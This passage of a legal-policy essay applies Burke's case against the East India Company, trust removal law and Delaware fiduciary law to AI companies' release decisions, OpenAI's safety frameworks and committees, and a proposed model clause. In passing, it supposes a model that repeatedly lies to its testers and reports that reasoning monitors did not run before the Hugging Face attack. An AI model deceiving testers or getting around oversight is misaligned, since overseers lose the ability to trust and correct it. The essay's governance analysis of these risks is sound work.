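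Burke's answer is consistent, but it leaves open who should decide whether the Company had broken the bargain. Parliament was judging the breach, though it had been a party to the bargain and had received money from the Company. English courts had a procedure, *quo warranto*, for testing whether a corporation was entitled to its powers. When opponents raised it, Burke complained that they were treating the fate of an empire like a lawsuit over a small borough. He was right about the difference in scale, but people usually want a court more when they have a great deal to lose.

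The more damaging objection was about patronage, the power to hand out jobs. A post in India could make a young man rich, and Hastings alone had 250 well-connected young men waiting for one. The bill would give these appointments to seven commissioners, all chosen by Fox's government. They would serve for four years, and the king couldn't dismiss them at will, so Fox's allies might control the richest source of jobs in the empire even after he lost office. Members of Parliament wanted such jobs for their sons and friends, so a bill that took power from the Company because of its corruption would also give the government a means of corrupting Parliament.

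Burke answered that the king was losing nothing, since he did not appoint anyone to the Company's offices as things stood. The commissioners needed four years because the abuses had taken 20 to develop, and either House could have the commissioners removed for misconduct. In his best point, Burke argued that the bill would end what he called the "influence of protection". An official who came home with half a million pounds and a great deal to hide would do almost anything for a minister who shielded him from inquiry, and this gave ministers more influence than handing out junior posts could.

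Burke's answer on Fox's choice of commissioners was weaker. "Whom should he name? Should he name his adversaries?" he asked. But Fox could have named people from more than one party, or let someone else choose some of them. Burke said he found the question of party advantage contemptible next to the suffering of 30 million people. He had a moral point, but he still had to get the bill past people who didn't trust Fox.

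### Defeat, and the long wait for 1858

The bill passed the Commons comfortably. George III, who detested the coalition, then let peers know that he would regard anyone who voted for the bill as his enemy. The Lords rejected it on December 17, 1783, by 95 votes to 76, and the king dismissed the government the next day.

It's hard to say how much of this was about patronage and how much about the king's dislike of his ministers. But the opponents didn't need to defend the Company's record in India, and Burke remarked that they had barely mentioned the interests of India's people. They could accept that the Company governed badly and still vote against giving its power to Fox's friends. Anyone who wants to take release decisions away from an AI company should expect the same objection to whoever would take over, which is one reason to settle who that will be before accusing the company.

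William Pitt the Younger, the new prime minister, learned from the defeat. His India Act of 1784 set up a Board of Control, of ministers and other members of the king's Privy Council, to supervise the Company's political, military and financial affairs. The directors kept their trade and most of their patronage. Pitt's scheme therefore avoided the main objection to Fox's, but it left the Company in place.

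Burke had predicted trouble for any arrangement of this sort. He said an active minister would reduce the directors to clerks, and an idle one would leave everything to them. If the minister and the directors both tried to govern, they would get in each other's way.

Supervision of the Company nonetheless continued. Its monopoly of trade with India ended in 1813, and from 1834 it was only a managing agency for the British government, according to HISTORY.com's *Charter granted to the East India Company*. The Crown took over the government of India directly in 1858, 85 years after the Regulating Act.

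Company rule may have continued after 1784 because supervision partly worked, and a Company under close control was no longer the body Burke had described. Another possible reason is that it suited ministers to govern through a company that would take the blame. Burke's fourth condition, that the body be incurable, may also encourage delay, because the easiest way to show this is to try a reform and watch it fail. Burke could point to ten years of failure under the Regulating Act. Pitt's Act introduced a new reform, so anyone who still wanted to end Company rule had to collect new evidence.

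Parliament renewed the Company's powers in 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853. Each time, it could have ended the Company's rule without proving a breach. It ended that rule only after a rebellion spread across northern India in 1857.

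## Applying the grounds for removal in trust and company law

Burke had to set his own conditions for taking power from the East India Company, and Parliament had to judge whether the Company met them. Trustees and company directors answer to courts, which have long experience deciding when such people have failed badly enough to lose their positions or pay for the damage. Most AI releases come from companies with boards of directors, so much of this law already applies to those directors, although it often protects them.

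Fiduciaries owe two main duties, loyalty and care. A director breaches the duty of loyalty if she votes to release a model to raise the share price before she sells her shares next week, even if she has studied the safety report closely. A director who votes for the same release without opening the report breaches the duty of care, even if he means well. Delaware law treats her breach much more severely than his.

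### Removing a trustee without proving misconduct

The leading English case on removing trustees is *Letterstedt v Broers* (1884), a Privy Council appeal over the estate of Jacob Letterstedt, which included a brewery in South Africa. Letterstedt died in 1862 and left most of his estate in trust for his daughter. He named three executors, two men and a company called the Board of Executors, and arranged for paid inspectors to examine the accounts twice a year. By 1866 both men were dead. The Board appointed nobody to replace them, ran part of the business through its own directors, and chose its own people as inspectors. The deaths had weakened the check on the Board, as deaths had weakened the check on Hastings in Bengal.

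The daughter sued over the Board's charges, and it agreed to refund £21,000. She later sued again, accusing it of corruption. The judges found that the Board had since made further charges it had no right to, but they didn't accept that it had concealed them, and they saw no proof of corrupt motives. They still removed the Board, saying that their "main guide must be the welfare of the beneficiaries" and that a trustee may have to go even if the accusations against him were exaggerated. They also made the daughter pay her own costs, because she had persisted with allegations of fraud that she couldn't prove.

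A court can remove someone from a job without deciding that he deserves punishment. Likewise, if the members of an AI company's safety committee had grown too close to the executives, a principal could replace the members without having to call them corrupt.

A chief executive could abuse this idea by quarrelling with the committee and then claiming that nobody can work with it. The Privy Council partly addressed this problem by holding that hostility between a trustee and a beneficiary is not enough to justify removal, though it counts if the trustee's conduct caused it. On that reasoning, a committee that annoys executives by delaying a release should be safe from removal, since it doesn't exist for their benefit.

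"Welfare" is still a vague test, and almost any evidence might bear on it. Kuhn (2026), in *In praise of Schumacher*, calls *Letterstedt* the leading case but complains that heavy trials over removing trustees are becoming more popular.

American legislators have been more specific. The Uniform Trust Code is a model law that 35 states and jurisdictions had enacted by 2021, according to the Commission to Promote Uniform Legislation (2021). Section 706 covers removal. In Utah's version, Utah Code's *Removal of trustee* (2025), a court may remove a trustee on any of these grounds:

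- The trustee has committed a serious breach of trust.
- Co-trustees are failing to cooperate, and this substantially impairs the running of the trust.
- The trustee is unfit, unwilling or persistently ineffective, and removal best serves the beneficiaries.
- Circumstances have changed substantially, or all the qualified beneficiaries want the trustee removed. Removal must also best serve all the beneficiaries and be consistent with the trust's purpose, and a suitable successor must be available.

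Burke wanted proof that abuse was habitual, but under the code one act can be enough. According to the drafters' official comment, quoted in Nonprofit Issues' *Multiple Breaches of Trust Can Constitute "Significant Breach” to Remove Trustee*, a serious breach may be a single act that causes significant harm or a series of smaller breaches that wouldn't justify removal on their own. The code's standard suits irreversible AI releases better than Burke's does.

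Utah's courts can also make orders to protect the trust while they consider removing a trustee. This is close to a power to suspend, which OpenAI's memorandum and Anthropic's policy lack.

In Utah, the person who created the trust, a co-trustee or a qualified beneficiary can ask a court to remove a trustee, and the court can also act on its own initiative. Massachusetts General Laws' *Removal of trustee* lets any beneficiary ask. A trust document can also set its own terms for removal, as ACTEC Foundation's *Removal of Trustees* notes, so the founders of a new oversight body don't have to leave the grounds to a judge.

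### Why honest directors usually win

Company law protects the people in charge more than trust law does. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted honestly and believed that they were helping the company. Unless a plaintiff can rebut that presumption, judges won't second-guess the decision, however badly it turned out. Without such a rule, directors might reject any product that could fail.

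Suppose an AI company's board reads the test results, listens to the safety team's objections, and releases the model anyway. The law probably protects that decision even if the safety team turns out to be right.

Careless directors are also well protected. Delaware's Supreme Court equates a breach of the duty of care with gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. Even then, a company's charter can spare its directors from paying damages, as Holland explains in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A charter can't do this for disloyalty or bad faith, so people who sue directors usually try to prove one of those.

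### Warnings that never reach the board

The usual test for when a failure of oversight counts as disloyalty comes from Judge William Allen's opinion in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Employees of a health care company had allegedly broken federal and state laws, and stockholders argued that the directors should have known. Allen thought directors must try to ensure that important information reaches them. But he would hold them liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, partly because he thought a harsher rule would discourage good people from joining boards.

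*Stone v. Ritter* turned this into a test with two alternatives. Directors are liable if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, they are liable only if they knew they were neglecting their duties.

In *Stone* the directors won, even though their bank, AmSouth, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly because its employees had failed to report suspicious transactions. Two men had used accounts at a Tennessee branch to run a Ponzi scheme, and at least one employee had suspected something in 2000. But the bank had a compliance department of 19 people, whose head briefed the directors every year, and a board committee reviewed the department's work every quarter. Holland wrote that the stockholders were trying to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

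The directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company, did worse. Strine's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) describes how listeria, a dangerous bacterium, spread through the company's factories. Tests for listeria came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. The board's minutes for 2014 mention sanitation only once, when an executive reported that an outside audit had gone well. In 2015 contaminated ice cream killed three people.

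According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report bad news. The directors answered that government inspectors visited the factories and employees had safety manuals. Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, replied that this showed only that managers were following routine rules. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold little except ice cream, so the directors had to make an honest effort to monitor it themselves. Strine was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so he had to assume the stockholder's factual claims were true.

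Model safety is surely as important to an AI company as preventing listeria is to an ice cream company. On paper, though, OpenAI and Anthropic look more like AmSouth than Blue Bell, because OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's board receives Risk Reports. A lawyer defending the directors would start with these. Strine noted that a court had dismissed a similar claim against General Motors' directors, even though customers had died, because the board had a system for reporting risks and the plaintiffs argued only that it should have been better. A weak safety committee might therefore be better at protecting directors from lawsuits than at keeping the public safe from models.

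A plaintiff would then have to show that the directors consciously ignored warnings from their system, not just that they missed them. That distinction may matter less in California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company either ignored warnings or missed them, but relies on unfair competition and nuisance law (California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

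Whether a release breaks any law may also matter. *Caremark* and *Stone* were about directors who had failed to prevent illegal conduct, and Blue Bell had food safety rules to follow. If no law forbids a release, directors can more easily present it as an ordinary business risk. Laws requiring AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks would weaken that defence.

Even a successful *Caremark* claim usually results in a payment and leaves the directors in office. Under section 225(c) of Delaware's corporation law, the Court of Chancery can remove a director only after a felony conviction or a judgment of disloyalty, and only if removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm to the company. A trust court following *Letterstedt* can consider whether a trustee should continue making decisions, whereas company law mostly leaves that question to whoever elects the board.

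### Whom directors serve, and who can take them to court

Directors of an ordinary company serve its stockholders. A stockholder who thinks the directors have harmed the company can sue on its behalf in a derivative suit. She must first ask the board to bring the case, or show that asking would be useless because the directors couldn't decide impartially.

A director's independence can depend on personal history. In *Marchand*, the stockholder had to cast doubt on the independence of eight directors, and the lower court found reason to doubt only seven. The eighth had worked at Blue Bell for decades and owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him. He had once voted against the chief executive on a governance question, which the lower court took as a sign of independence. Strine disagreed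 because suing a friend is much harder than voting against him. An AI company's directors may likewise be independent when they discuss a release but much less so when someone asks them to sue the founder.

Sections 362 and 365 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* require directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. But section 365 also provides that directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or the effect of the company's conduct on them.

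A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and didn't choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company doesn't by itself create a conflict. If the directors have no conflict, a failure to balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter provides that it does. The founders of an AI company could include such a provision, and anyone who takes the company's public purpose seriously should check whether they have.

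Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. Section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. Anthropic opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50, so about 18,000 shares would have been enough that day. Two percent of OpenAI's company would have cost $10 billion at the $500 billion valuation reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*.

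At least two holders met that threshold after OpenAI's restructuring. The nonprofit held about a quarter of the company and Microsoft about 27%. OpenAI had also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so Microsoft was unlikely to sue OpenAI for releasing too many models. The nonprofit was a better candidate, but its directors might have to sue themselves because they could also sit on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice required only that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors not serve on both boards.

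Directors of a charity must serve its purpose. Ordinary members of the public generally can't sue them for abandoning that purpose, so the attorney general sues on the public's behalf. For OpenAI's nonprofit, that is Kathy Jennings in Delaware, acting for "all of humanity", or Rob Bonta in California.

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings, who represents humanity's interest in OpenAI's mission, also has other duties. Her spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this sort of intervention "does not happen often" and usually involves nonprofit hospitals. Her review of OpenAI took more than a year, and she hired an outside law firm and financial advisers to help.

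Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which means it serves a stated aim instead of named people. According to the account published by the Harvard forum in 2023, the company could enforce the trust's terms in court, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough of its stock for long enough. If those terms still apply, the power to hold the trustees to a public purpose belongs to those with a financial interest in the company.

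### One rushed release, three boards

Suppose a company is a week from closing a $10 billion funding round. Its safety team wants three more weeks to find out whether a new model could help people attack water utilities. The chief executive tells the board that investors expect a launch before they sign. The directors read the safety team's memo, discuss it for an hour, and approve the release. None of them plans to sell shares. Two months later, attackers use the model to cut off a city's water for four days.

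If this is an ordinary company, the directors will almost certainly win any suit over their decision. They wanted the money for the company, which is a proper reason, and they read the memo first. Their reporting system worked, since the warning reached them. The city's residents may be able to sue the company for the harm, but they can't claim that the directors were disloyal, because the directors owed them no loyalty.

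If the company is a public benefit corporation, the minutes of the meeting matter more, because they may show whether the directors weighed the residents' interests against the funding, as they should have. If they did, section 365 protects them unless the choice was so bad that no sensible person would have made it. If they discussed only the money, they failed to balance the two at all. A stockholder with a large enough stake could sue, but since none of the directors had a conflict of interest, the failure wouldn't normally count as disloyalty, so a charter clause could spare them from paying damages. A judge could order them to balance these interests properly in future decisions, but that wouldn't help the city much.

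If a charity's board made the decision, the directors have to explain how releasing the model three weeks early served the charity's purpose, and it isn't enough that the investors wanted it. OpenAI has argued that building advanced AI takes far more money than it first imagined, and a director could honestly believe that losing the funding would hurt humanity more than a hurried test would. A court might well accept this, especially if the directors had made the argument at the time. But if the records show that they only wanted to make the company more valuable, they were pursuing the wrong purpose. Holland lists deliberately acting for a purpose other than the corporation's interests among the standard examples of bad faith, and for a charity those interests are its mission.

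| Body | Whom or what the directors serve | Who can sue over the breach | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Stockholders | A stockholder, on the company's behalf | The directors win |
| Public benefit corporation | A balance of stockholders, people affected and the stated benefit | Stockholders with 2%, or $2 million of stock if the company is listed and that is less | The directors probably win; if they never considered the public, they may lose but pay nothing |
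| Charity | Its purpose | The attorney general | Depends on whether the directors honestly believed that the early release served the purpose |

OpenAI's company falls between the last two rows, because its directors may consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. The residents can't bring the case under any row. The body with the strictest duty has the fewest people who can enforce it, and an attorney general who is busy with hospitals may never take up the case.

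### Whether all public power is fiduciary

Some legal scholars think fiduciary duties should reach much further. Evan Fox-Decent argues in *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011) that the state is a fiduciary for everyone under its power. A parent makes decisions that a child can't make, and owes the child loyalty even though the child never agreed to this. Fox-Decent thinks the state is in a similar position because it holds powers that private people aren't entitled to use for themselves. Evan Criddle applies the idea to government agencies in *Fiduciary Foundations of Administrative Law* (2006), and Ethan Leib, David Ponet and Michael Serota apply it to judges in *A Fiduciary Theory of Judging* (2013).

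The theory is attractive for AI because it doesn't require the public to have delegated anything. If unchecked power over other people is enough to create a duty, a company that exposes a city to cyberattacks might owe a duty to the city's residents, even though they never dealt with the company. Leib and Ponet have also argued that political fiduciaries should talk with the people they serve instead of guessing at their interests. Companies that claim to work for humanity have mostly guessed at people's interests without consulting them.

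Seth Davis criticised the theory in *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014). A private fiduciary usually has a defined group of beneficiaries and a reasonably clear goal, such as preserving a family's money, whereas public officials serve people who want incompatible things. A road may help commuters but ruin a neighbourhood, and a duty of loyalty to both groups doesn't help an official decide whether to build it.

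In *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism* (2020), Samuel Bray and Paul Miller examine claims that the US Constitution imposes fiduciary duties. They think supporters of these claims misunderstand private fiduciary law and read philosophers such as Locke too literally. In their view, Locke called government a trust to explain why power has limits, not to provide grounds for a lawsuit.

Defenders can reply that private fiduciaries also serve people with opposed interests. Letterstedt's daughter was entitled to the income from his estate for life, and her children would get the capital after her death, so she would gain from risky investments with high returns while they would gain from safe ones. English law requires trustees in this position to hold "the scales impartially between different classes of beneficiaries", a phrase from *Cowan v Scargill* that Alexi's *the duty of trustees* quotes.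 Fox-Decent and Criddle similarly say that, for a state, loyalty to many people at once means treating them fairly.

This is only a partial answer. Letterstedt's will divided the property between his daughter and her children, so a judge could at least see what each was supposed to get. No comparable document sets out what each person should get from AI. Some people with incurable diseases would accept a good deal of risk to get better AI for medical research, while a hospital that can't afford to update its computers would rather wait. A small country may want a model's weights published so that it doesn't have to depend on an American company, even though criminals would get them too. The phrase "benefit all of humanity" doesn't settle these disputes, and a court that claimed to find the answer in the duty of loyalty would be making policy. Delaware's legislators seem to have seen this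 difficulty when they told directors to balance interests but stopped most people from suing over the result.

The objection is much weaker when directors put themselves or their investors first. Patients and hospitals disagree about how much risk to accept, but neither group gains when a director hides a test result to protect the value of her shares. Nobody has to rank their interests to see that she has betrayed both. The same is true of a board that knowingly switches off its safety reporting, or a committee that approves whatever the chief executive sends it.

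The water case is harder because the directors can plausibly claim that the money would eventually help everyone. Davis's objection applies to the extent that they honestly weighed the city's risk against those benefits, but not if they never considered the city. A court could more easily tell which happened if the company had written down, before the investors called, how much risk to outsiders it would accept to get funding.

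## Writing a public-good standard that commercial interest cannot override

A company writing its standard in advance might state a purpose, forbid certain reasons for a decision, set measurable limits on risk, or require a procedure. OpenAI has used all four, and its documents show how people can follow the wording of each and still fail the public.

### Stating a purpose

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". This purpose is broad enough to cover harms that nobody foresaw when it was written. If a model made millions of users dependent on it in a way that no safety test measures, the directors couldn't claim that this was irrelevant to their mission.

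Unfortunately, almost any decision also fits the mission. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blames the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 on a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. But OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, compared AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. They may well believe this, and may be right. But a director who wants to launch early to please investors can publicly give the same reason.

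A company can make its purpose more specific. In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. People could check whether OpenAI had kept that promise. But the promise isn't legally binding because OpenAI left it out of its certificate of incorporation, as noted in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan.

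### Forbidding the profit motive

Under paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation may consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". On everything else, they can balance interests as directors of other public benefit corporations do. The rule is in the certificate of incorporation, so it binds the directors under company law as well as under the agreement with California.

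A director who votes for a release because it will raise the share price breaks this rule even if the release goes well. Nobody has to wait for a disaster or argue about whether she gave the public enough weight against the stockholders, because she should not have considered the stockholders' interests.

A director who thinks sincerely but foolishly about humanity still complies with the rule. The rule applies to the board and the Safety and Security Committee, but under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on a release. Paragraph 8 doesn't mention executives who aren't directors, so one of them could weigh the revenue from a launch, and the board would have to notice and correct the decision.

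Directors can also get around the rule by treating money as part of the mission, as the charity's directors could in the water case. The nonprofit has its own financial interest. At the restructuring, it held stock worth about $130 billion and a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the committee towards speed.

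Since the nonprofit is a stockholder, a strict reading of paragraph 8 would stop directors from considering its gains too. The strict reading seems better, even though a director could object that the nonprofit's gains are humanity's, given its promise of $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Without the strict reading, directors could bring back nearly every commercial reason by pointing out that the nonprofit owns a quarter of the company.

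### Measuring the risk

Thresholds depend less on what directors were thinking. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic training meaningfully more help in making known threats than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, an expert could use it to develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known biological agents. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and even during development for a Critical one.

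A threshold lets a company commit itself before a particular model is ready and before anyone has been hurt. But it doesn't cover harms the company chose not to measure. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that helped someone steal an election might not meet that definition.

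A standard that depends on judgment also lets a holder of deployment authority reach the answer they want. OpenAI's advisers use "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and safeguards at the High level must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this standard "super vague" and says it's unclear how much assurance would be enough.

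A standard can be weak because of the measure it relies on. In late 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed industry limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they suggested basing these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its model much more capable while staying within the limit, by letting it reason for longer. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's own figures, because they come from its internal code.

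Paragraph 11 of the memorandum lets the Safety and Security Committee order safeguards or a halt even where the thresholds permit release. For example, the committee can stop a model that scores just below High on cyberattacks but has repeatedly lied to its testers. Executives therefore have less to gain from choosing tests that the model will narrowly pass.

Paragraph 11 gives the committee a power but no duty to use it. Members who never use it don't breach that paragraph, though they may breach their duties to the nonprofit. The paragraph also refers to halting a *release*, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The committee can probably intervene earlier, because paragraph 9 covers "model development and deployment", but the details of its approval right are in a contract that OpenAI hasn't published.

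### Requiring a procedure

A company can also promise to follow certain steps, whatever it then decides. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

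It is easy to prove that a required safety case is missing, even to a judge who knows nothing about AI. The requirement also covers dangers for which nobody has set a threshold, since the people writing the safety case have to explain why they think the model is safe.

A company can still write a bad safety case. If executives announce a launch date and then ask staff for the safety case, the staff know which conclusion they are supposed to reach. The company will have followed every step of the procedure, and the safety case may even help it in court.

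Optional steps are weaker still. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each move from research to internal use and then to release. But the review's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, so nobody can show that OpenAI broke the procedure by skipping these steps.

### What counts as "safety and security"

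Paragraph 8 applies only to "safety and security issues", which the memorandum does not define. These issues include the committee's own "actions and decisions", but paragraph 9 gives the committee the right to approve actions "relating to safety and security", so deciding what it can approve still requires a definition. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to publish the contract, which may contain one.

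Suppose a defence ministry offers OpenAI $2 billion to use its model for choosing targets. An executive could say this is a sale, and the committee's job is to check whether the model works as intended. On that reading, the directors may count the $2 billion in the contract's favour. But the contract also determines where the company deploys the model and whom the model might kill, which sounds like a safety issue. The word "security" adds to the confusion, because the company might mean protection against hackers while the ministry means national defence. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's actual contract with the Pentagon, and the answer isn't public.

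A launch date should count as a safety issue whenever changing it would cut short a test or leave a safeguard unfinished. Moving a launch from Tuesday to Thursday to avoid a rival's announcement affects nobody's safety, but launching two weeks early does if the testers needed that time. OpenAI seems to accept that timing can affect safety, since it has said it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

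The monitoring budget looks least like a safety decision, because no model is waiting for approval. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A finance director might propose halving the monitoring and call it ordinary cost control. Yet OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble didn't run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. Even a flat budget might amount to a cut, since OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

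OpenAI disputes the report that it disbanded its Preparedness team and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If executives can shrink such a team as a routine reorganisation, they don't have to consider whether the change serves the mission.

In all these cases, it is useful to ask whether the decision could noticeably change the risk of serious harm to outsiders. The executive who wants to win the contract, meet the deadline or save money should not be the one who answers.

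### When a company can rewrite its own standard

OpenAI's mission is its most general promise and the hardest to change. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend it, and California's attorney general gets advance notice. The memorandum has no similar rule for risk thresholds. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and the company's leadership decides whether to make them, although the board can reverse a decision.

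In May 2026 OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework, which differs from the older document in important ways:

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury to thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
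| Models at the most dangerous level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No express halt to development |
| Outside testers | OpenAI will use them if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may" consult them |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered in some cases | Covered mainly for the risk that they get around oversight |

OpenAI (2026) said that the newer framework applies the relevant parts of its approach to specific legal obligations, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, including for practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down" and doubts OpenAI's commitment to what that framework leaves out.

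The criticism is partly fair. The newer framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm and covers more kinds of risk, and the older promise about outside testers already had many exceptions. But the promise to halt development, which could cost OpenAI the most, appears only in the older document, which no law required. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the newer framework, so it had a good reason to keep expensive promises out of it.

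The halt is also weak because it lasts only until OpenAI itself has "specified" safeguards for Critical models. The company expected to update the framework before any model became that dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, 2026, that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. Not For Private Gain complained that the framework still had no safeguards for such models and that OpenAI was improvising them.

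OpenAI paused some work when Astra approached the threshold, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger controls in August. Those controls may be good. But if a company can end its own halt by writing a list of safeguards, the halt protects the public only as well as those safeguards do, and the company writes them while the halt is delaying a valuable model.

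OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would make the world more dangerous anyway and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. It must first confirm what has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them, and safeguards stronger than a reckless competitor's may still be weak.

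Anthropic went further by dropping its main promise, which was to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models. The promise appeared in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, but not in Version 3, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace and the public will be less safe.

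That could be true, especially if several companies are only weeks apart. But Anthropic has to estimate its own lead, and it has a financial interest in the answer. The new policy also provides for a pause mainly when Anthropic is far ahead, which is when a pause would hurt it least. Anthropic can still pause by choice. According to InfoCom, it recently delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, for reasons it said were unrelated to any safety incident. It deserves some credit for that, but it had not pledged to pause, so nobody could have accused it of breaking a pledge if it had carried on.

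### Lost benefits, and different publics

A standard that counted only harms would favour never releasing anything. If a model can find security holes, hospitals could also use it to repair their own systems, and every week of delay leaves those systems exposed.

Suppose a model would save the public $10 million a week, so delaying its release by three weeks for extra testing costs the public $30 million. The testing has a 2% chance of finding and fixing a flaw that would otherwise cause $5 billion in damage, so on average it saves $100 million, and the company should wait. If the chance were 0.5%, the testing would save only $25 million on average, and the company should release the model now.

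Suppose the delay would also cost the company $100 million in profit. If the directors add this to the $30 million, even the testing with a 2% chance of success no longer looks worthwhile. Excluding the company's profit makes that testing worthwhile again, while still counting everything the public would lose. Real probabilities are much harder to estimate, and some deaths and permanent changes shouldn't be priced in dollars at all.

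The arithmetic also treats the public as one group, though the memorandum mentions several. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all humanity, but Bonta signed on behalf of the people of California, and OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters there and create jobs. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the L.A. Times. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a Californian official won't always want to slow down a company on behalf of people in Kenya.

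Altman and Brockman think society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, and those are the questions societies are likely to disagree on. Bonta and OpenAI disagree even about what the Hugging Face attack shows about the company. In response to his suit, OpenAI said he was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

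A written standard can't settle such disagreements, but it can make decision-makers state which groups they expect will gain or lose, so that those groups have something specific to dispute.

### A model clause

A purpose, a ban on certain reasons, thresholds and a procedure each make up for some of the others' weaknesses, so a company should probably use them all. It could adopt something like this:

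> In any decision that could materially change the risk of serious harm to people outside the company, including decisions about customers, dates and budgets, directors and executives shall weigh only the benefits and harms to the public, including benefits lost through delay. Money the company or its investors would gain is not a public benefit, however they plan to spend it. Nobody may approve a release that crosses a published threshold without the safeguards required at that threshold, and the safety committee may also stop a release that crosses no threshold. Before deciding, decision-makers shall record their reasons and who is likely to gain or lose. The committee, whose members may not work for the company or sit on its board, shall settle any doubt about whether this clause applies. Nobody may weaken this clause, a threshold or a required safeguard without the committee's consent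 and 90 days' public notice, and the change shall not apply to a model already in training.

The reasons for its phrases are as follows:

- **"Could materially change the risk"** replaces the undefined "safety and security". It covers a cut to monitoring but leaves a harmless change of launch date to the marketing department.
- **"Serious harm"** needs a published definition. The newer framework's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion are a start, but a city could lose its water for four days without reaching either.
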